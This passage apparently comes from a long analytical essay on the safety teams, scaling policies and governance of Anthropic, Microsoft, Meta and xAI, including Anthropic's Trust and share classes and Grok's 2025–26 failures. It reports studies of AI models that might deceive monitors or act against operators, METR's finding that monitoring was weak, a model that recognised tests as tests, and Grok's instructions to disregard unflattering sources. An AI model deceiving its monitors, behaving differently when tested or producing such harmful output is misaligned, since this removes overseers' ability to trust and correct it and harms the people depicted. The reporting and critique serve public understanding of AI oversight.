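For its first two years Anthropic mainly did research. Olah resumed his interpretability work, and other researchers studied alignment by training language models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Clark ran policy. Deep Ganguli built a group to study societal impacts, such as bias in the models and the ways people use them. By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude. No written rule required the company to wait, but it held Claude back, partly for fear of setting off a commercial race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic launched Claude the following March.

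Other groups came later, as the models grew more capable and more people used them. Logan Graham leads the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and the Safeguards group works to prevent misuse of the company's products.

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, less than two weeks after leaving OpenAI. TechCrunch reported that he would report to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, and that Anthropic researchers already working on how to supervise very capable models would report to him. Schulman followed in August but left after about six months.

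Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder, was the first author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper. In October 2024 he became the officer responsible for applying Anthropic's safety framework. Leike therefore answered to someone who both helped build the models and had to approve them. Amodei had held a similar combination of jobs at OpenAI. Both arrangements have the same weakness, which is that they work only as long as the person who holds both jobs takes safety seriously.

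The Frontier Red Team, by contrast, belonged to Clark's policy division, Fortune reported in September 2025, so its testers did not answer to the people training the models. In March 2026 Anthropic combined the team with its Societal Impacts and Economic Research groups to form the Anthropic Institute. Clark leads the institute as head of public benefit, while Sarah Heck took over public policy. The change separated Anthropic's testers from its lobbyists, and about six months later Google made roughly the opposite change.

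Anthropic also publishes some of its internal disagreements. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would act against their operators and contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, co-wrote the report. Anthropic released it with a separate review by two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and an outside review by METR. A written internal review is useful partly because a manager can't suppress it as easily as a remark in a meeting.

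The interpretability team is the clearest case of a founding group that survived while its work changed. In December 2026, according to Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the team moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work with nearer-term benefits. Complete explanations had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were improving. Anthropic already uses such tools in its product monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

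The difficulty of the science is a more likely cause of this change than commercial pressure on the most academic of the founding groups. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had announced a similar change a year earlier, at a company with a different history and far more money. Still, fewer people at Anthropic will now be looking for a complete explanation, which might have given some assurance about models that can deceive their monitors.

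### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required specific safeguards at each level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

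If testers had been unable to rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have had to block dangerous requests and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. If it could not do both, it would have had to withhold the model, regardless of customer demand. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" such models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

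The policy also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, which Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, held before Kaplan. Under the 2025 version, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The officer also received staff complaints, including anonymous ones, that the company was breaking its policy, and had to tell the board about serious breaches. On paper, the officer had more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which could only make recommendations.

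However, the officer's power depended on a policy that the company could change. The chief executive and the officer could propose changes, and the board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The Trust could not veto them.

In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the policy's security standard for the third level of safeguards so that it no longer had to protect against theft by some of its own employees. The timing was convenient, because Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied that level. Anthropic may have been right that no company could meet the old standard, but a promise is weak if the company that made it can relax a difficult requirement a week before having to meet it.

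### February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned on 9 February 2026. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. In a public letter he wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and at Anthropic. He did not name any decision he objected to, and said he wanted to explore a degree in poetry. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work but that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its safeguards as a whole.

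Fifteen days later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause. Sharma may have known the rewrite was coming, but his letter didn't mention it, and no public evidence connects the two events. His team continued without him. The resignation is better evidence of strain among the safety staff than of any particular failure.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety. A single company could not achieve the security required at the highest levels. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

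Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old promise with recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of the company's own goals, and regular Risk Reports, some of which outsiders must review. An appendix still commits Anthropic to delaying a dangerous model if the company believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

That condition will rarely be met while several companies are within months of one another, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has been met. OpenAI's Charter clause on assisting a rival had the same flaw, and OpenAI never used it.

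Unclear tests are a good reason for changing the policy, but Anthropic could have changed what triggers a pause and still kept the pause. If a pause depends on a single test result, everyone who wants the model has a motive to treat an ambiguous result as a pass. A Risk Report has to set out the whole argument, which gives critics something to check.

The argument about competitors is harder to accept as a reason for changing course, because it was just as true in 2023, when the founders knew that OpenAI and Google might not stop. Stopping had become far more expensive by 2026, when Anthropic had billions of dollars in revenue to lose.

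In *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, describes such reasoning as leading to a cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. Path dependence requires this kind of self-reinforcing process, though this one operates between companies more than inside any one of them. OpenAI had already loosened its framework in a similar way in 2025.

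Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the policy for a different reason. According to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she thinks Anthropic had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary harms, such as chatbot errors and fraud, and was now dropping a "veneer of safety". If she is right, the change mattered less than other critics thought, because the old policy had not addressed the harms that concern her either.

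The same week, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to allow "all lawful use" of its models and kept its limits on their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Google signed a Pentagon deal two months later. Anthropic was evidently still willing to lose money over a principle, so fear of losing business can't fully explain why it gave up the pause.

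The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025 and five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision lets the company correct mistakes, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to keep track of what Anthropic currently promises.

### A trust that chooses directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated mission and the interests of people affected by the company against investors' profits. The founders thought this form was too weak on its own because it permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). They therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

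The Trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect their own successors. It owns a special share that lets it elect and remove certain directors. The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, set a safety team's budget or order the company to withhold a model. The board can do all three, so the Trust's power depends on whom it elects and how those directors vote.

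Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Trust appointees became a majority in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. But another Trust appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that this left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty in late October, so for at least five months Amodei could have broken ties on the board that is supposed to oversee him. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

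Anthropic also had not published all of the Trust's rules. In 2023 it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. When loops wrote in early October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important company decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. loops describes a weaker power in the certificate of incorporation, which entitles the Trust to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that its directors can try to stop them.

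The trustees have changed too. In 2023 they included Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. By October 2026 the four trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. They are independent-minded and have long experience, but none is an alignment researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

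One trustee, the judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might later want a job at Anthropic has a reason not to quarrel with its executives, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar did the company favours as a trustee. A ban on such moves for a few years after a trustee leaves would remove that reason.

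### What the stock listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the month before, divides the company's stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9 per cent of the general vote, however many shares exist |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose |
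| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Unlike investors in most listed companies, Anthropic's can't replace the directors if they dislike a costly safety decision. The company admits in the filing that their votes will generally not affect the result. The Trust's share never expires. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders' share lapses only when fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the holding company for 90 days, so five would have to leave.

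The listing therefore protects the founders and the Trust from investors, but it does less to protect the Trust from the founders. The Trust holds four of the board's seven seats, a majority of one. For one of those four, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing a TechCrunch article. The committee can do the same if the Trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

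If this director usually votes with the three whom the founders elect, the founders' side has a four-to-three majority. It keeps that majority if the Trust tries to replace the director but the committee refuses and the employees support the committee. This is what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

The employees could also side with the Trust. Many joined because of the company's reputation for safety, and a vote gives them a formal way to object without resigning. But OpenAI's employees acted together in 2023 to bring back Altman, and Anthropic's employees own stock that would probably lose value during a long pause.

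Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when safety and commercial interests collide. For most purposes, the founders can. The Trust's directors could say no to the founders if all four agreed and the designated director's seat was secure, but they have had no public dispute with management that would test this.

Shareholders without votes can still put pressure on a company. Mowshowitz estimates from the filing that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing and has $131 billion on hand. It has to keep selling increasingly capable models to pay for most of that, regardless of who elects the board. As Mowshowitz understands the filing, Anthropic's plan for doing so depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly do the work of building better ones.

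### METR's reviews and the November statement

METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's Risk Reports under the new policy. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) criticised the argument in May, and Anthropic planned changes to the public text. METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for the planned changes, but still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

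Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from very low to low. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

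METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because Anthropic's models couldn't carry out a long deception unnoticed, which makes them safe in that respect whether or not they would try. But Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, which is steadily removing that reason. METR's finding is therefore much less reassuring about 2027 than about July 2026.

METR's reviews are also the best evidence in favor of the new policy. Anthropic gave confidential material to outsiders, who published a conclusion that embarrassed the company a month before its stock listing. The original policy had not led to outside criticism this detailed. But METR can only advise, and Anthropic did not have to stop anything when METR found the company's argument inadequate.

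The Center for AI Safety was much harsher. On 18 November, the day before trading began, it published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which ends by calling on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) announced the campaign. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) summarises its three charges, which are that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it weakened its policy in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

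The signatories listed with *The MisAnthropic Statement* include Nobel and Turing prize winners and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Some have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on openly available models. The signature of Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind, is harder to discount because he has worked for years on the same technical problems as Anthropic's safety staff.

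The February charge is accurate, and Mowshowitz's reading of the filing supports the charge about self-improvement. Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. It supported California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but in 2026 it gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

Amodei had answered much the same criticism in October, in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. He listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict filters on biology questions, the delay of a model called Mythos, and the dispute with the Pentagon. He argued more broadly that Anthropic starts a "race to the top" by showing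 that a company can build AI responsibly, and that such practices are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".

That argument has some support. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which would have been less likely if a small laboratory with weak models had written the first one. But the argument can justify almost anything that keeps Anthropic in front, including dropping the promise to pause.

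In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, argues that a company that takes on the job of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to force it to do so. Anthropic would answer that it has called for the whole industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz says that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that the only part of its proposal it will carry out by itself is letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

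### Lasting teams and weaker promises

Anthropic's safety groups have been more stable than OpenAI's. The interpretability and societal-impact groups have existed for most of the company's history, and Leike has led alignment research there for longer than OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted. This stability helps the research because experienced people stay and can train recruits.

Anthropic's safety groups attract staff and reassure customers, and their research makes Claude behave better. A company that cared only about profit might pay for much of the same work, so having these groups does not show that Anthropic has kept its founding commitment. METR also found weak monitoring at a company with many safety researchers, so employing them does not guarantee good checks.

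Dropping a promise does not show that a company has become reckless. Anthropic's founders seem to have exercised restraint when they thought it was right, with or without a written rule. The company held Claude back in 2022, before it had any policy, and there is no public record of it pausing training under the promise it later made. In April 2026, two months after withdrawing that promise, it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at hacking, and first gave selected organisations time to repair their software.

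With a written promise, outsiders know in advance which finding would stop a model, so they can see whether the company kept its word. They cannot do this if they have only the company's good judgement to rely on. Since February 2026 they have had to rely more on the founders' judgement, and the share structure keeps the founders in charge as long as three of them stay.

Anthropic's safety groups may have lasted because of imprinting, the lasting influence of early choices. But their survival could just as well depend on particular leaders, since none of the co-founders has left. OpenAI's safety teams also looked secure while Amodei, and later Sutskever, was there to defend them. The loss of Anthropic's commitment to pause training is consistent with competitive pressure, and possibly some lock-in. In 2023, a six-month pause would mostly have lost the company time. Anthropic now has $800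 billion of computing to pay for, so a pause of that length could threaten its survival.

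## Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Billions of people used Microsoft and Meta products long before either company tried to lead in AI models. Their early safety groups were responsible-AI teams, which focused on how those products could harm the public. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, aimed to build frontier models from the start. By then, several rivals had safety teams it could have copied.

### Microsoft's rules and its advisers

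Microsoft set up the Aether committee in 2017 to advise its leaders on the ethics of AI. Aether's members mostly had other jobs at the company, and they could recommend actions but not require them. In 2019 Microsoft added the Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules. Under its Responsible AI Standard, product groups must assess a system's likely effects early in development. They must also report sensitive uses, such as a system that could injure someone or cause them to lose a job, for further review. When Microsoft published a new version of the standard in June 2022, it also began withdrawing a feature of its face-analysis service that was supposed to infer people's emotions.

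Microsoft's Ethics and Society team worked directly with designers. It was largest in 2020, with about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. It created a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do. A former member said that people would read the office's principles without knowing how they applied, and that the team's job was to show them.

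Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in October 2022. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained why in a meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He said the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He also said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of the work moving into product groups. On 6 March 2023 he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

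Microsoft said publicly that over six years it had increased the number of people doing this work in its product groups and in the Office of Responsible AI. That may be true, and most of the 30 had found other jobs inside the company. But the recording is better evidence of the motive. Executives rarely name competition as the reason for cutting safety staff, and Montgomery did so when he had no reason to expect an outside audience. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

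One of the team's last projects was a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The team had found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium produced pictures almost impossible to tell from the artist's own, and it suggested blocking the names of living artists. Microsoft did not need the team's agreement to launch the tool. Employees told Platformer that the company launched it in several countries without blocking the names, while Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns.

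The Office of Responsible AI probably outlasted Ethics and Society mainly because its impact assessments were required. A product manager could ignore Ethics and Society and still launch, but skipping an assessment broke a company rule, and Microsoft needed staff to read the assessments. The same difference protected OpenAI's release tests better than its advice on AGI. The office also belonged to Microsoft's legal and policy side, so an AI executive under orders to move faster could not close it. It also helped Microsoft deal with governments and corporate customers, who want to see written rules.

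An office can also last because it seldom stops anything important. The emotion feature is evidence against that explanation, but it was a small product. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing, a large product, in India, reportedly without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Written rules kept the office in existence but did not guarantee that the company would follow them under pressure.

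Microsoft depended mainly on OpenAI for its most capable models until 2025, when a new agreement freed it to pursue AGI on its own. That year Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who ran Microsoft's consumer AI division, formed a superintelligence team. Microsoft had published a Frontier Governance Framework that February. It requires tests for hacking, advanced autonomy and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff must then argue in writing that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, and the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision.

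On paper, the people who train Microsoft's models do not make the final decision on releasing them. Six years after the office opened, the company could add frontier models to its existing procedures. A harder test would come if governance executives wanted to hold back one of Suleyman's models that Microsoft badly needed, but no such dispute has become public.

### Meta's scattered teams

Meta has broken up two such teams, apparently for different reasons. Margaret Stewart, a vice president at what was then Facebook, started the Responsible Innovation team in 2018. Its two dozen or so engineers and ethicists consulted academics, users and privacy specialists about the possible harms of new features. Meta disbanded the team in September 2022. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, attributed the decision to cost-cutting. Meta had just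 reported its first fall in revenue since it went public, and its shares had lost more than half their value that year. The company said it remained committed to the team's aims and would reassign most of the staff, though it did not guarantee everyone a job.

Cost-cutting is a plausible explanation, because Meta was shrinking many other teams as well. The decision also shows that the company ranked the team below the metaverse, its project for shared virtual worlds, in which it was still investing $10 billion. Stewart had published a post about her optimism about responsible innovation a year earlier.

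Meta formed its Responsible AI team in 2019, according to McKay's *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*. The team studied whether Meta's AI systems were fair and safe. In November 2023 Meta moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products and some to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023), which summarised a report in The Information. *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, in IBTimes UK, quoted Meta spokesman Jon Carvill as saying that the members would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts" on responsible AI.

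In a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at the start of that month, Meta (2023) had written that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team". Meta disbanded the team within weeks. It said the team's members could do more good beside the engineers building the products, which is the usual argument for embedded staff and may have been sincere. But if Meta believed this, it had little reason to advertise the separate team to a government just beforehand. The most likely explanation is that the people writing Meta's policy documents did not know the team was about to be broken up.

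In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its assessments of privacy and social risk. Until then, human reviewers had to approve most changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of conditions to meet before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still judge new or complicated ones.

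Automation could give reviewers more time for difficult cases, since many changes to an app are trivial. The questionnaire is a weakness because the product team that wants to launch fills it in, and its questions, written with older dangers in mind, may miss a new kind. According to NPR, Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of automating only the easy cases.

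None of these groups tested models for catastrophic risk. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In it, Meta promises to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, unless safeguards can reduce the risk. This promise matters more at Meta than at most companies because Meta had long published the weights of its Llama models, and it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

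In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg put Meta's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI. The division has its own alignment researchers, led in early 2026 by Summer Yue, who had also worked at Scale. Meta's alignment staff therefore answer to the executive Zuckerberg hired to catch up with OpenAI and Google. In April 2026 the division released its first model, Muse Spark, and reported tests under a revised framework. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. This makes the model's good behaviour in tests less reassuring, but Meta decided it was not a reason to delay the release.

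Publishing an unflattering outside result is an improvement on 2023, but outsiders can't tell from it whether anybody below Wang and Zuckerberg could have stopped the launch. Meta has dissolved or dispersed its responsible-AI teams each time its priorities changed, and has been able to start new safety work each time it wanted some. It has not had a safety group that lasted long enough to argue with several generations of managers.

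### xAI's adviser and its small safety team

Fortune (2023) reported that when xAI launched in July 2023, it named Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as a safety adviser and had recruited researchers from DeepMind and Microsoft. Musk had called for a pause in AI development a few months earlier and presented xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI. An outside adviser can warn a company about its plans but doesn't regularly test its models or take part in choosing launch dates.

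xAI published its written rules later, starting with a draft risk framework in February 2025, in time for an international AI summit in Paris (xAI, 2025). The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development". Strict rules are easier to write when they don't apply to any of a company's current products. xAI promised an update within three months and took about six. The updated version, dated 20 August (xAI, 2025), addresses malicious use and loss of control, and sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

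In July, between those two documents, xAI released Grok 4, the model behind its chatbot, without publishing any account of safety tests. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless. Both worked for competitors, and OpenAI and Google had published some of their own safety reports late. Hendrycks said xAI had done some testing for dangerous capabilities, according to Fortune (2025). If he was right, nobody outside the company could check that testing.

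For most of 2025, the xAI team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three people, according to two sources who spoke to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Norman Mu, who led safety training, later counted the company's first official framework and its first model cards among the team's achievements. That is creditable work for so few people, but it also suggests they had little time to investigate odd results.

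### Grok's failures and the company's answers

Grok got into public trouble at least four times in about a year.

| Date | What happened | xAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | Blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without approval |
| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated answers and cast doubt on the Holocaust | Blamed an unauthorised change, promised a review of future changes and published its instructions |
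| July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | Deleted posts, apologised and removed the instructions it held responsible |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Grok made sexualised pictures of real people on request, including some who looked like children | Limited the tool to paying users, then blocked some images where they were illegal |

More safety researchers would not necessarily have prevented the first two failures. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed the February change on a recent recruit from OpenAI, but a company lacks a basic control if one new employee can rewrite a public chatbot's instructions. Requiring a second person to approve each change takes little time or money. xAI said it would adopt such a rule after the May failure, and the July failure followed within two months. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025),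 members of Congress then asked the company what testing it did before each update and whether it had followed a different process in May.

*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) later quoted two former employees. One said that engineers put their work straight into the live product and that for a long time no person reviewed it. The other said that staff made many launch decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. Although both were anonymous, their accounts fit the company's own explanations for the first two failures.

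The image scandal is stronger evidence because staff foresaw it. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, safety teams at X, the social network that xAI had absorbed in March 2025, repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could make sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams had trouble finding out which team at xAI to tell. One person who worked with the image generator estimated that it had complied with about 90 per cent of requests to "undress" someone since the spring. In early December, three senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and Grok's behaviour, including Mu, announced that they were leaving. That month xAI built its image editor into X, where anyone could reply to a photograph and ask for a new version.

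The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Salvaggio (2026) noted that xAI first replied to the press that "legacy media lies". Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors, and that when users tricked the model, the company fixed the fault immediately. After X announced its restrictions, the Post's reporters found that people in the United States could still make sexualised images in the separate Grok app.

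The two or three people on the AI safety team were mainly supposed to prevent catastrophes, so the team's small size explains less about the images than headlines implied. X's staff, at least, could detect the danger, but xAI failed to act on what they found. The company also had a commercial reason not to act. Musk was pressing staff to raise the number of seconds people spent talking to Grok, and average daily downloads rose by 72 per cent in the first weeks of January, during the scandal.

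Virginia and Oregon sued over the images in November 2026. Virginia's attorney general argued in the complaint that "Weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The complaint cites Grok's published instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "girl" did not necessarily mean a child. xAI answered that such material has no place in Grok and that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. It had sued one of those users in July (Maruf, *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*). On 1 December, New Mexico sued Musk personally, alleging that his companies ignored years of warnings (MadRobot, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*). These are allegations, and Virginia's and Oregon's rely heavily on press reports,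 but xAI wrote the instructions itself.

### Under SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in early February 2026. Within days two more co-founders left, so half of the original 12 had gone. One of the two was Jimmy Ba, who had led both research and safety, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). Musk reorganised the company around four products, and the chart he published showed no safety team. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

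One of Field's sources said that "safety is a dead org at xAI" and that the company had let the team go. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job and dismissed separate safety departments as fake, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). He is partly right, since a department that can't delay anything is mostly for show, but he could have fixed that by giving the department some power. The source's account may be out of date or too sweeping, because Siddiqui and colleagues found that xAI was advertising new safety jobs after the scandal. There is no public count of how many people it hired.

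xAI kept its written framework after the acquisition. It had replaced its August document on 31 December 2025, the day before a California law requiring such frameworks took effect, and on 30 June it issued another version that borrows terms from the European Union's code of practice (xAI, 2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* recounts that when Musk testified against OpenAI that spring, he was asked about the company's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, and replied, "Why would it be a card?" He may only have been teasing a hostile lawyer, but xAI publishes the same kind of document, which it calls a model card.

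By November the subsidiary had been renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. The states have named SpaceX as a defendant, so a much larger business could now have to pay for what Grok does. This may be the most practical change for oversight, because it gives SpaceX's managers a reason to ask about safeguards even if Grok's engineers do not.

### A late start or a leader's choice

The best evidence that Musk was not the problem comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and sued the company in June 2026. He says Musk told staff to obey the law and set up proper safety testing, and that Ba ignored this. *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Ba of misrepresenting a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests required in Europe, until Musk intervened. Ba also allegedly said he would rather release an unsafe model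 than a poor one. Kim says Ba dismissed him that September, just before he was due to present his safety findings to company leaders.

The court has not tested any of these claims, and Kim has an interest in showing that he was carrying out the owner's wishes when his manager fired him. He is also now president of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit whose director advised xAI. Still, a plaintiff suing Musk's companies gains little by making up favorable claims about Musk. If Kim is right, xAI is a clear example of what can go wrong when one person leads both research and safety, as Amodei once did at OpenAI.

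Kim's account is compatible with that of the former employee who told Field that Musk wanted a more "unhinged" model because he sees safety as a form of censorship. Musk may want tests for weapons and legal compliance but object to limits on what a chatbot will say or draw. But he chose Ba, and drew the new chart himself when Ba left. He was also in the office constantly from the spring of 2025, so he had every chance to notice that two or three people were doing the testing.

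Musk's record at X is weaker evidence of hostility to safety than critics assume. Australia's online safety regulator found that after buying the company he cut its trust and safety staff by 30 per cent and its safety engineers by 80 per cent. *Under Musk, the Grok disaster was inevitable* treats this as a warning of what followed at xAI. X was 16 years old when he bought it, so a late start can't explain the cuts. But Musk has said he cut about 80 per cent of X's entire workforce. Safety engineers were therefore cut at about the same rate as the workforce as a whole, which points more to a preference for very small staffs than to a particular dislike of safety.

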